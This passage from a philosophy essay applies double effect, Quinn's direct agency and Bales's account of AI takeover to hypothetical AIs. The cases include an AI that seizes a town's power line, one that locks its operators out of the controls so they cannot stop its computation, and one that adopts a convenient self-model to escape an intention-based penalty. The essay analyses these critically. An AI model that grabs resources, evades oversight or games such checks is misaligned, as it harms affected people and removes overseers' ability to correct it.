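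One direct reply is Joshua Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). Stuchlik's later book chapter, *The Closeness Problem* (2021), argues that critics have exaggerated the difficulty and that the doctrine doesn't need a criterion of closeness. Harrison Lee disagrees in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025), which distinguishes several versions of the objection, combines two of them into a dilemma, and argues that nobody has solved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, too, no clear resolution has emerged.

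The disagreement doesn't affect the pollution variant, where the smoke is a side effect by the standards of Finnis, Grisez and Boyle and also by FitzPatrick's. Only a criterion that also counted the tactical bomber's killing of civilians as intended would count the smoke as intended. Closeness matters in the diversion variant because the AI gains the same thing that the town loses.

### The loop trolley

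Using a causal model may not solve this problem, because although it replaces descriptions with variables and equations, somebody has to choose the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how much the result depends on that choice with a trolley case known as the loop. A trolley is heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, which rejoins the main track just before the five. A man is on the side track, and the trolley will stop only because it hits him.

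Their test is whether the agent would still have a reason to act if an outcome were held fixed. Suppose the person at the lever assigns −1 to each death and −0.1 to pulling the lever. Pulling it, which results in one death, is worth −1.1, and leaving it alone, which results in five, is worth −5.

In one model, "the trolley hits the man" is a variable with two effects: the man dies and the trolley stops. If we guarantee the hit and leave the lever alone, the man dies and the five live, which is worth −1. That is better than the −1.1 from pulling the lever, so the agent intends the trolley to hit him. If we guarantee only his death and leave the lever alone, the trolley kills the five as well, for a total of −6. Pulling the lever is still better in that case, so the agent doesn't intend the man to die.

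If the model leaves out the hit, the man's death itself stops the trolley. If we then guarantee his death and leave the lever alone, the trolley stops and the result is again −1. Under this model, the agent does intend his death. The tracks, the lever and the agent's preferences are the same in both models, but the agent has the terror bomber's excuse only in the one with separate variables for the hit and the death.

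### Three graphs of the diversion

The same move is possible in the diversion variant. As in the earlier variants, the AI gains 10 by finishing the computation, loses 1 by acting and gets 0 by doing nothing, so taking over the line has a net value of 9. Here are three ways to draw the diagram.

In a *fork*, the AI's decision has two separate effects. It gives the AI current and takes current from the town. Only the first effect leads to the finished computation.

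In a *chain*, the decision takes current from the town, the town's loss frees that current for the AI, and the AI uses it to finish the computation.

In a *single-variable* graph, the decision determines whether the town or the AI holds the line. If the AI holds it, the computation finishes. "The AI has the line" and "the town has lost the line" describe the same value of the variable.

To test whether the AI intends the town's loss, we guarantee the loss, let the AI do nothing, and see whether it ends up with at least 9.

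| Graph | Value of doing nothing if the town's loss is guaranteed | Does the AI intend the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0, because the AI still has no current | No |
| Chain | 10, because the town's current goes to the AI | Yes |
| Single variable | 10, because the town's loss is the AI's gain | Yes |

In all three graphs, the AI takes the same action with the same consequences, including the loss of power to the same houses. It doesn't intend the cold or the danger to people on medical equipment in any of them, because those effects, if added, would follow from the town's loss of power and lead to nothing the AI values. Even an assessor who rejects the fork has shown only that the AI intends to deprive the town of electricity, not that it intends anyone to suffer as a result.

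### What could settle the right graph?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest looking at the agent's own concepts. If the person at the lever can't even imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him, they think the appropriate model has no separate variable for the hit. *Hyperintensional Intention* takes a similar approach, since its logic ties what an agent intends to the decision problem it faces and doesn't treat equivalent descriptions as interchangeable. This approach favours agents that draw finer distinctions, although it fits double effect's concern with the agent's own plan. The person at the lever would intend to kill only if they couldn't separate the collision from the death. A very capable AI could probably imagine some way of separating any harm from any means, and so would intend fewer harms than a simple one that did the same things.

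The physical mechanism is harder to redefine. Suppose a storm, rather than the AI, had brought down the wires inside the town. If the data centre was already on the same line and received whatever power the town didn't use, the current would flow to the AI without its doing anything, so cutting off the town really was the AI's means. If the AI would still have to throw a switch to connect the line, the storm alone wouldn't help it, so cutting off the town was not its means.

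The fork also leaves out the part of the mechanism where the AI takes a line that can't supply both places. The fork goes straight from the decision to the result, just as the terror bomber goes straight from dropping bombs to people seeming dead. FitzPatrick's question to the bomber therefore applies to the AI, which must explain how it means to get its current.

Physical facts alone can't settle whether the AI intends the town's loss, though. After the storm, neither the town nor the AI has any current, and the single-variable graph has no value for that. If we add a third value, "nobody", the test shows that the AI intends to hold the line itself. The town's loss is now distinct from the AI's holding the line, because the town also loses out when nobody has the current. This brings back the closeness problem of whether an agent that intends to hold the line thereby intends the town not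 to have it. The original graph avoided that question only because it couldn't represent the AI holding the line separately from the town not having it.

That leaves a rule fixed by the assessor. The rule might require a single variable whenever one party's getting something consists in another's losing it, which would build FitzPatrick's criterion into the choice of variables. This would have the odd result that someone who buys the last loaf in a shop intends the next customer to go without. Defenders can accept this, since the doctrine restricts intended *harms* and missing out on a loaf is seldom a serious one. Knobe's findings are a greater worry, because assessors may merge the variables when they dislike the outcome and separate them when they approve. They can limit this bias by choosing the rule before they see the case and applying it to outcomes they like too.

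For the diversion variant, I would combine the mechanism with such a rule. I would use the storm to check whether the chain is correct and, if it isn't, treat the taking of the line as one fact about who has it. The agent's own concepts would still matter for whether it knew that the town was on the line at all. Either way, the AI intends the town to lose its current. An assessor who follows Finnis, Grisez and Boyle would reject the rule, and the mathematics would not prove that assessor wrong.

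### Why an agent might prefer the fork

Using an agent's own model to determine what it intends is riskier when the agent can influence that model. People have long been tempted to describe their own intentions in convenient ways. FitzPatrick quotes Anscombe's warning against treating intention as an inner act that people can direct wherever they like. Anscombe held that the circumstances, with "the immediate facts about the means you are choosing to your ends", largely determine which descriptions of their intentions people must admit.

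Suppose the company subtracts 20 from the AI's utility whenever the AI's own model counts a serious loss to the town as intended. With the single-variable graph, taking over the line is worth −11, so the AI leaves it alone. With the fork, the penalty never applies and taking over the line is worth 9. An AI that can choose between the graphs therefore gains 9 by adopting the fork, and the penalty does not protect the town.

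An AI could come to represent its gains and other people's losses separately without setting out to deceive anyone. If training rewards systems for finishing computations and penalises them for harms that they represent as intended, it will tend to favour systems that happen to separate the two. Ordinary experience may not correct them, because the fork and the chain predict the same results for everything the AI can do in normal conditions. If it takes the line, it has current and the town has none. If it doesn't, the town has current and the AI has none. The predictions differ only when something else cuts off the town.

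An investigator can use that difference. If a storm blacks out the town and the AI, seeing that current is on its way, drops its plan to disconnect the houses, its behaviour fits the chain, even if its stated model is a fork. No such experiment can distinguish the fork from a model that treats the AI's gain and the town's loss as one fact, because an AI with either model would still throw the switch after the storm. When behaviour fits two descriptions equally well, an AI that stands to gain from one of them shouldn't choose between them.

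## Does an AI that seeks power intend that people lose it?

In the diversion variant, the AI's gain is the town's loss, which is why its intention is hard to describe. But an AI could get much of what it might seek without anyone else having to lose power. For example, it could become more powerful by working out how to build better batteries. Whether a power-seeking AI intends that people lose power therefore depends first on whether its gain requires their loss.

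### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Arguments about convergent subgoals concern power-to, because they rest on the idea that money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal.

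Bales warns against an argument that confuses power-over with power-to. The argument is that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it, and whenever one party gains power, another loses it. That last premise is plausible for power-over, which is always over someone, but the premise that AI systems will gain power is about power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power-to by getting rich, and her patients can do more as well.

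Even power-over need not disempower anyone. Bales borrows an example from Amy Allen of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains, but with the players' consent and for their good. Bales reserves the word "domination" for power-over that is illegitimate. He also describes two other ways people could lose power to AI. "Incapacitation" is losing the ability to build a decent life, for instance because food and shelter are out of reach. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. If they kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, they could live well and still have no say in most of what happened.

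The way an AI acquires power-to can cause these losses. Some resources can expand. For example, a new mining technique may leave everyone with more metal. Other resources are limited, at least in the short run, and whoever takes them leaves less for others. The AI in the pollution variant adds to the valley's electricity, while the AI in the diversion variant takes what is already there. An AI with modest goals needs modest resources, but one whose goals cover long periods and large scales could have reason to take nearly everything. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

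An AI with power-to could also use it to get power over people, either to make them work for it or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires a fairly narrow range of ability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI couldn't control people, and a strong enough one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. He isn't sure that the zone exists. Even within it, an AI might do better by paying people than by forcing them, since force invites retaliation.

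All these conditions concern what happens to people. They leave open whether the AI aims at it.

### Quinn's direct and indirect agency

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offered a version of double effect that doesn't depend on whether the agent intends harm. He wanted to condemn the terror bomber even if she intends only that the civilians seem dead. On his version, it is enough that she intends something for them that in fact harms them. An agent engages in harmful *direct* agency if:

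1. the agent deliberately involves people in something;
2. the agent does this to further a purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved";
3. the harm they suffer comes at least partly from that involvement.

Harmful agency is *indirect* if the agent doesn't intend to involve the victims as a means to her goal, or if that involvement doesn't contribute to their harm. Agency can be direct even when the harm itself is useless to the agent. The terror bomber intends her bombs to strike the civilians, and that kills them, so she acts directly even if she says she doesn't intend their deaths.

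Quinn speaks of "involving" people rather than affecting them because of an example he credits to David Lewis. A bomber wants enemy leaders to see an explosion over a city and conclude that the city is gone. The leaders will see it an instant before the blast reaches anyone, so his plan doesn't require any physical effect on the residents. But the bombs must still go off above them, and Quinn counts that as involving them.

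Under Quinn's principle, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm. He applies it only to acts that infringe some right the victims would have had whatever the agent intended.

Quinn distinguishes two kinds of direct agency: *opportunistic*, in which the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and *eliminative*, in which the agent removes an obstacle that the victim presents. He suggests that killing opportunistically is harder to justify than killing eliminatively. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, adds that eliminative harm is still harm as a means, since the agent clears the way by getting rid of the victim. In his example, a man escaping a murderer must cross a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it. If he shakes the bridge to tip her off, he kills her eliminatively. If he simply runs across, knowing that she will fall, her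 death is a side effect.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the victims were absent. An opportunistic agent would lose something it was counting on, while an eliminative agent would have no obstacle to remove. An agent that causes the harm only as a side effect could carry on exactly as before.

Bales's two reasons for an AI to seek power over people fit this division. An AI that seeks power to use people's labour acts opportunistically, and one that seeks it to stop them from interfering acts eliminatively.

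### The valley and the atoms

In the pollution variant, the AI would build the same generator even if the town were empty. It doesn't intend anything to happen to the residents, so their illness is indirect harm under Quinn's principle.

In the shutdown variant, the AI acts eliminatively. It gains nothing from the operators' presence, and if they had left permanently, it wouldn't need to cancel anyone's access. McMahan's hiker suggests a contrasting case. Suppose the AI moves its computation to another site because electricity is cheaper there, and foresees that the operators' controls won't reach it. The operators lose control just as completely, but as a side effect of the move.

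It is less clear whether the lockout is *harmful* direct agency, because Quinn's definition requires that the people the agent deliberately involves be the ones who suffer. If the machine later injures residents of the town, their injuries would be indirect harm, even though the lockout made them possible, because the AI deliberately involved only the operators. For the operators, the answer depends on whether losing control is itself a harm.

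The diversion variant is also eliminative, because the residents do not help the AI and their demand for electricity is an obstacle that it removes by disconnecting them. This assumes that the AI intends the disconnection, which it does if it gets its electricity by taking the town's. Under Quinn's principle, the cold houses and the failing medical equipment are then direct harm, because they result from a disconnection that the AI intended. This holds even though the harms themselves fell outside the AI's intention in all three graphs of this case.

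Someone who describes intentions as narrowly as possible could still deny that the AI intends anything for the town. Quinn's principle doesn't refute this, because it too has to start from some account of what the agent intends. Fischer and colleagues similarly argue that Quinn needs the notion of closeness he hoped to avoid. If he requires the harm to come from exactly the aspect of the victims' involvement that serves the agent, his principle again fails to cover the terror bomber, since she needs the victims only to seem dead. If he doesn't require this, he has to say how closely the harm and that aspect must be connected.

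Ownership complicates the diversion variant further. The philosopher Jonathan Quong extends the ban on using people to cover uses of their rightful property, and *The scope of the means principle* examines that extension critically. If Quong is right and the town owns the line, the AI may be exploiting the residents after all. The absence test gives two answers here, because the AI would get its current without a struggle if the residents had left this morning, but would have no line to take if nobody had ever lived there. The eliminative reading still fits better, since the AI needs the line but not the people, and taking what they built is already wrong as ordinary theft.

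The fourth case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He remarked in 2008 that an AI might destroy people without hating or loving them, because it had another use for their atoms. This AI wants the matter in people's bodies and would have less of it if they escaped. Its agency is therefore opportunistic, the kind Quinn thought hardest to justify, even though its indifference makes the harm sound like a side effect and the same amount of other matter would have served it equally well. Under Quinn's principle, the AI is not excused by a narrow description on which it intends only to rearrange some atoms, because that rearrangement is what it intends for the people and what kills them.

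An AI that strips a whole valley for silicon without separating the people from the soil would be harder to condemn on these grounds. If it would have done the same to an empty valley and lost nothing it cared about, it isn't using their bodies, and their deaths are a side effect, however certain. Bales takes Yudkowsky's remark to be about the first kind of AI, one so insatiable that it won't give up even the resources in human bodies, and he notes that nobody has established that AI systems will have goals like that.

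An AI too powerful to be in Bales's Goldilocks zone no longer needs to use people's labour or guard against their resistance, so it loses both reasons for seeking power over them. It could still ruin them by poisoning their air or building over their farmland, and much of that harm would be indirect. Quinn's principle could therefore provide a weaker objection to a very powerful AI than to a moderately powerful one, even if people suffered more.

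### Does the principle catch too much?

Defenders of double effect usually say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if somebody else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm as a means. The soldier's body shields the others in both cases, so he seems to intend the harm too when he throws himself. Quinn's principle counts both cases as direct agency, along with the use of overwhelming, lethal force in self-defence. If these acts are permissible, the contrast between means and side effects can't explain why.

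McMahan had already suggested another possible explanation in his 1994 paper. He argues that certain facts, which he calls "nullifiers", cancel the usual significance of intending something harmful for a person. One is consent. The soldier consents by jumping, but the man who is shoved does not. Another is that the victim isn't innocent, as with a culpable attacker. A third is duty. A court that summons a juror deliberately involves her in something that restricts her freedom, but she has a duty to serve.

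None of these excuses the lockout. The operators didn't agree to lose their access, and they have no duty to let the computation finish. They also aren't like culpable attackers, since stopping a machine they are responsible for is part of their job. The AI would have a better case for locking out hijackers who had seized the controls to cut off the town's electricity.

Nullifiers replace part of Quinn's own solution, which was to apply the principle only where the agent infringes an independent right. McMahan tests that restriction on a man who asks his wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. The chance of lightning is one in a million, but it strikes and kills the uncle. Quinn's restriction gives the right result, because the request infringes no right. In a second version, the man makes the same request *hoping* that lightning will kill his uncle so that he can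 inherit. This request infringes no independent right either, so Quinn's principle gives no special reason to object to it, though it should.

McMahan therefore drops the restriction and looks at what the agent intends and believes. On his revised version, an agent who intends to involve someone in a plan acts directly if the intended effect on that person meets one of three conditions:

- The effect is itself bad for the person.
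- The agent believes that the same effect is bad for the person under another description.
- The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or a high probability of it.

The hopeful nephew meets the first condition, because McMahan treats exposure to a risk of harm as bad in itself. The AI in the diversion variant meets the third condition, because it knows that disconnecting the houses will endanger people who need medical equipment.

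Fischer and colleagues think Quinn's principle also misclassifies cases of getting someone out of the way. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in a library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story. He knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. Quinn's principle counts this as direct agency, but Fischer and colleagues think it closely resembles the tactical bomber's case, since Sam's death is of no use to Jack. Quinn's classification seems defensible, though, because Jack gets rid of Sam by a method he knows to be deadly. An AI that emptied its control room by sending the operators on an errand it knew would kill them would be doing the same, and few people would call their deaths a mere side effect.

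Their other examples are more troubling. A bomb is about to go off next to some valuable books. In one case, we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away. In another, we carry it to the table where she is working and run. The bomb kills her in both cases. The first is direct agency and the second indirect, so the second should be easier to justify, yet it seems just as bad. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the second case is so objectionable partly because Mary's death serves no purpose. People made ill by the valley AI's smoke could likewise object that their illness serves no purpose.

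Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, defend a version of Quinn's principle with more conditions. It applies only where a good cannot be achieved without harming someone, the harm is the least serious that will suffice, and the agent foresees it. Direct agency then needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, other things being equal. These conditions appear to exclude the library cases because neither death was necessary, since we could have sent a robot in the first and told Mary to leave in the second. They would also exclude a valley AI that chose a dirty generator when a clean one was available. Its conduct may still be indefensible, but for reasons other than the difference between direct and indirect agency.

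Nelkin and Rickless also disagree with Quinn about the right that direct agency infringes. Quinn thinks this right depends on the agent infringing some other right of the victim's. Nelkin and Rickless defend an "independent right", which could explain why the hopeful nephew's request is wrong even though it would otherwise be innocent.

Together, these revisions answer the objection that the principle applies to too many acts, but we can no longer use it alone to determine which acts are permissible. An assessor must also decide whether the victim consented, whether the victim had a duty to bear the harm, and whether the agent could have avoided causing it.

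### Is losing control a harm in itself?

The AI intends to lock people out as a means to its goal. It intends a harm only if the inability to stop it is itself bad for people.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party can dominate another merely by being able to interfere at will. A servant whose master could beat him with impunity is dominated even if the master is too kind to do it. Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI and argues that we should want to avoid such domination even by a friendly system. Bales agrees that very capable AI systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense, but he takes no position on Pettit's and Sparrow's views and concentrates on power that an AI actually exercises.

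Unchecked power is bad partly because someone may misuse it. If McMahan is right that exposure to risk is itself bad, locking out the operators harms people whenever the operators would have caught dangerous mistakes. Pettit goes further and claims that a servant is dominated even if the master is certain never to strike.

Even on Pettit's view, losing access to a machine isn't always a harm. When a company cancels a former employee's password, she loses some power-to, but nobody gains power over her. The same is true of the operators if the valley AI cancels their passwords but controls only its own processors. Being unable to stop a calculation may be a nuisance, but it doesn't let the AI make them do anything. If the AI also runs the valley's power line, it can threaten to cut people off. Only the operators could have prevented that, so cancelling the same passwords gives the AI power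 over everyone in the valley.

Calling this domination risks circularity, because domination is *illegitimate* power-over. If the AI's power is a harm because it is illegitimate, and the lockout is wrong because the AI intends that harm, the argument may assume what it sets out to prove. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, quotes Nelkin and Rickless making a similar objection to the idea that people must not aim at evil: if "evil" already means something wrong, it can't explain why aiming at it is wrong. Bales offers a partial solution, suggesting that the legitimacy of power-over plausibly depends in part on whether its holder could use it against people's interests, or without being responsive to them. An assessor can find out whether the AI could use its power in these ways before deciding whether the lockout was wrong.

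The AI may still not intend to dominate anyone. Its plan requires that the operators be unable to stop the computation, but not that the AI have power over the town. Suppose the operators have a second switch that would return the power line to the town and leave the computation running on a generator. Disabling that switch wouldn't help the AI finish the computation, so if the AI disables it too, it must have some further aim. If it leaves the switch alone, it isn't trying to keep control over the town.

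When locking the operators out of a single switch also leaves the residents with nobody to protect them, whether the AI intends both depends on how we settle the closeness problem. On FitzPatrick's criterion, it does, because the residents' lack of protection consists in the operators' being locked out. On Quinn's principle, the AI has intentionally involved only the operators. If they live in the valley, it has deliberately removed their own protection against a machine that controls their electricity, which is harmful direct agency if domination is a harm. Their neighbours lose the same protection as a side effect.

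The size of the harm depends partly on how long the lockout lasts. An AI that needs the lockout only to finish a single computation could give the controls back as soon as the computation is done, but an AI whose goals have no end point would always have some reason to keep the controls.

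## Why would intention matter morally, and does the reason hold for a machine?

Whether an AI intends a harm affects what it may do only if an agent's intention can make an act wrong. Most moral philosophers once thought it could, but by 2009 they no longer agreed, and the doctrine of double effect was probably a minority position (McMahan 2009, *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*). As an editor of the journal *Ethics*, McMahan had read several submissions from junior philosophers who dismissed the doctrine in a footnote.

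### The pilot who looks inward

Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection concerns the tactical bomber and the terror bomber. In McMahan's version, both bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, but the terror bomber chooses the facility only because bombing it is the best way to cause an explosion large enough to destroy the hospital. Both pilots make the same movements, kill the same children and help to win the same war.

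Suppose one of the pilots asks in advance whether he may drop his bombs, and we don't know which one he is. If intention matters, we have to tell him that it depends on what he would be trying to do. Thomson thinks this answer is absurd, because the pilot should decide by considering the facility, the hospital and the war, not his own intentions.

Thomson also imagines a doctor who dislikes a dying patient. The patient wants a drug that will relieve his pain but also kill him, and the doctor gives it to him, delighted to be rid of him. The doctor's motive is bad, but the patient shouldn't have to wait until a kinder doctor comes on duty. Thomson concludes that believers in double effect confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad.

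T. M. Scanlon, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, argues that people use a moral principle both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. Looking back, we might criticise him for treating profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he had to keep his word, the answer would have been that he had promised. Breaking the promise was wrong for that reason, and his motive shows only a fault in how he decided.

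Scanlon treats the bombers in the same way. The rules of war permit deadly force only for a military objective, and the force must be proportionate and used with precautions. Destroying a munitions plant is a military objective, but killing civilians to lower morale isn't, so terror bombing is wrong whatever the pilot has in mind. A raid that would both destroy a plant and demoralise the public is permissible only if destroying the plant alone would justify it.

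This approach would not excuse the valley AI. In the shutdown variant, an assessor would ask whether finishing a computation justifies taking a machine out of its operators' control. If it doesn't, the lockout is wrong, and the assessor doesn't need to find out why the AI cancelled the operators' access.

Scanlon leaves open whether intention is ever fundamental to permissibility, but he describes cases in which it matters indirectly. If someone is telling a friend about his plans to run for office and she secretly intends to run for the same post, she shouldn't let him go on, because she would wrong him by letting him confide in her on a false assumption. An AI would wrong its operators in much the same way if it asked for their passwords, supposedly for maintenance, while planning to lock them out.

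### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

McMahan answers that believers in double effect have never told people to inspect their own intentions. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually doesn't form an intention until she has decided what is permissible. The terror bomber is different because he already has a reason for dropping his bombs, and he may want to know whether it is permissible to act on it. Thomson herself agrees that this reason can't justify killing children. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the doctrine, because it takes permissibility to depend on the character of particular agents. He answers it by distinguishing types of act from individual instances.

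These replies explain how intention could matter but not why victims should care about it. Frances Kamm argues that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he act only for a good reason. They can't point to anything his intention does to them, since the tactical bomber would have killed them too.

McMahan replies that Kamm's argument would also undermine the distinction between killing and letting die, which she and Thomson both accept in many cases. He imagines that an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. You then realise that his organs could save several other people, but that the enemy might damage them. You shoot the man in the head before the enemy can kill him, breaking your bones anyway. He would have died at the same time if you had done nothing, yet he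 seems to have had a right that you not kill him. If his rights can depend on who kills him, it is hard to rule out in advance that they also depend on why. This is a good reply to philosophers who want to keep the distinction between killing and letting die, but not to consequentialists, who can give up both that distinction and the one between intended and foreseen harm.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, asks why ending a war sooner by killing civilians doesn't count as a military advantage under Scanlon's rule for war. She suspects that the rule is tailored to separate the two bombers, and argues that Scanlon needs to justify it without relying on intention. Scanlon offers part of such a justification for medical cases. He holds that people have special authority over their own bodies, so a doctor can't justify letting a patient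 die on the grounds that the patient's organs would be useful.

That idea is close to Quinn's rationale for double effect. Quinn thinks that harmful direct agency is harder to justify because it involves an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes". The terror bomber's victims can object both to being killed and to being treated as material for his plan, while people who die near the munitions plant can object only to being killed.

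Moschella bases the doctrine on natural law theory instead. On this view, choosing to destroy a basic good such as life, even as a means and with regret, sets a person's will against that good and gives them the character of a killer. Accepting a death as a side effect doesn't shape their character in the same way. Moschella also gives a practical reason for limiting absolute prohibitions to intended harm. Every choice neglects some good that another choice would have served, so nobody could obey an absolute ban on damaging basic goods. She accepts that her defence of double effect depends on natural law theory, broadly understood.

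### The chairman who didn't care

Even if intention matters, a problem remains because people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some participants read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

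The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories, but 82 per cent of the people who read about harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally, but 30 per cent said he had acted intentionally when the order took them out of it. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

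The chairman's indifference closely resembles the valley AI's. If people judge machines as they judge chairmen, most will say that the AI in the pollution variant intentionally made the town ill, but few would say that it intentionally cleaned the air if its generator happened to replace a dirtier one. Knobe's agents were human, so someone would have to run the experiment with an AI to find out whether people do judge machines this way.

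Part of the trouble is that "intentionally" has more than one sense. Scanlon points out that people sometimes use it to mean only that an agent knew what it was doing. In that sense, the chairman harmed the environment intentionally in one version of the story and helped it intentionally in the other, but most participants denied that he helped it intentionally. This wider sense therefore can't explain why the two groups answered differently.

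When jurors, survey participants or paid reviewers judge whether an AI intended some harm, their answers may partly reflect how much they disapprove of it. If an assessor uses those answers to show that the AI acted wrongly, the argument is circular. It would be better to ask something that doesn't invite a moral judgement, such as whether the AI would have changed its plan if the harm had been impossible.

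### If the wrong lies in the agent's attitude

Moschella's rationale is hard to apply to a machine. She holds that people shape their characters through free choices, in which nothing but the choice itself determines what they do. A computer program that picks the plan with the highest expected utility doesn't choose in that sense. It's also unclear whether such a program takes the offensive attitude Quinn describes. The valley AI's plan depends on taking the town's electricity, but the AI may have no view about whether the town is there to serve it.

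Her practical reason applies more easily to machines. An AI that runs a power station or a shipping network will affect so many people that it can't avoid every foreseeable harm, so its designers can't sensibly forbid it absolutely from causing any. They could absolutely forbid it from using serious harm as a means. But this is a reason to choose a rule that a machine can follow, and doesn't show that the machine does something morally worse when it breaks the rule.

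The ethics of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars raises a similar problem about rights. Philosophers usually think that if one person has a right not to be harmed, others have a duty not to harm him. A machine that can't understand moral reasons seems to have no duties. If such a machine acts so independently that nobody else is at fault either, it is unclear who has violated the rights of the person it kills.

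Treating the death as bad luck, like a death by lightning, seems to give too little weight to the victim's rights. Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. McMahan objected that morality can't constrain a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate anyone's rights. Designers could program a machine to behave as though it had duties. That might protect people just as well, but the machine still wouldn't be acting out of respect for them.

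If using someone as a means is wrong only because of what it reveals about the agent's attitudes, then a robot with no attitudes may apparently push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, even though a person may not. People could then get round the prohibition by having a robot do the pushing. Designers can avoid this by choosing rules that refer only to the victims, such as a rule never to kill civilians, but those rules need a justification that doesn't depend on attitudes.

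### If the wrong lies in what happens to the victim

Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, offers a version of double effect that doesn't refer to intention. He thinks the usual version gives an agent's purity of heart far too much importance, even when the agent is human. Suppose you can save either five drowning swimmers or a rival of yours. You are going to save the five, so your rival will drown whatever your intention. Mind-readers promise to rescue a child as well, but only if you save the five partly so that your rival will die. If people could choose their intentions, Nye argues, it would be monstrous to let the child die in order to keep yours pure.

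Nye's alternative is that a benefit counts for much less in favour of an act if it comes at someone else's expense. He gives the example of Alastair, who is about to push an unsuspecting man in front of a trolley to save five people. You could warn the man. Nye thinks that if you may not push him yourself, you also may not keep quiet so that the five will benefit from his death. The same would hold if a robot, a giant vacuum cleaner or a moving steel rod were about to push him.

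On this view, the doctrine applies to the AI in the diversion variant even if the AI has no attitude towards the town. A valuable result of its computation, such as a new medicine, would do little to justify taking the line, because it would come at the town's expense.

Removing intention from the doctrine may also change what it forbids. Nye suggests two ways to define benefiting at someone's expense. Under the first, which adapts Quinn's principle, the victim's involvement must both produce the benefit and cause the harm. The pollution variant doesn't meet this definition, because the townspeople play no part in producing the electricity. Under the second, the benefit must depend on an event that produces the harm. The pollution variant meets this definition, because burning fuel produces both the electricity and the smoke.

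Much tactical bombing does too, since the same explosion destroys the factory and kills the people nearby. Nye accepts this, because he doubts that such bombing is as easy to justify as people suppose. But it removes the contrast between terror bombing and tactical bombing that draws some readers to double effect. Quinn's definition preserves that contrast, provided that an assessor can tell what part the victims play in the plan. For an AI, the assessor would need to examine how the plan works, but not whether the AI is conscious of carrying it out.

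### Whose intention counts?

Suppose the company in the valley wants only the results of the computation but foresees that its AI will take the town's power line. The town's loss could then be a means in the AI's plan and a side effect in the company's.

If double effect condemns attitudes, this arrangement could leave nobody to condemn for using the town as a means, because the AI has no attitudes and the company doesn't aim at the loss. The company would still have to satisfy the proportionality condition and take precautions, because it knew what would happen. It might have been reckless if it had known only of a risk, or negligent if it had failed to notice an obvious one. It might also owe the town compensation even if nobody was to blame.

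But the company's claim that it only foresaw the loss may not be true. If it knows that the computation needs more electricity than it has bought, and that the town's line is the only other source, it is relying on the AI to take that line. Taking the line is then part of the company's plan, even though a machine does it. The claim is more plausible if the company has bought enough electricity but knows that the AI may seize more as a precaution. The computation would then finish without the town's line, so the company could prevent the seizure and still get what it wants.

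On Nye's version, the company can't excuse itself by saying that the AI did the taking. The company is like the bystander who keeps quiet while Alastair pushes, except that it also built the AI. Scanlon's approach leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Before switching the AI on, the company should ask what the AI will do, who will suffer and whether the results are worth it. It can't answer any of those questions by saying that nobody at the company wants the town to go dark.

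A believer in double effect would judge whether the company acted permissibly by examining the company's plan, but an engineer who wants to work out what the AI will do next has to examine the AI's plan.

### What intention predicts

Someone who agrees with Thomson that intention doesn't affect whether an act is permissible can still use an agent's intentions to predict its behaviour. Scanlon also allows that an agent's reasons matter when we criticise how it made a decision, and those reasons help predict its later decisions.

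Jonathan Bennett doubted that the two bombers differ much in this respect. Moschella quotes his remark that the tactical bomber, too, "relentlessly and ingeniously pursues" a path that inevitably leads to the civilians' deaths. She replies that the tactical bomber will still choose an hour when fewer people are nearby, or a more accurate bomb if he has one. That is true if he cares about civilians, but an indifferent bomber might not bother. Even if neither bomber cares about the victims, though, only the terror bomber has to change his plan if the civilians leave the night before.

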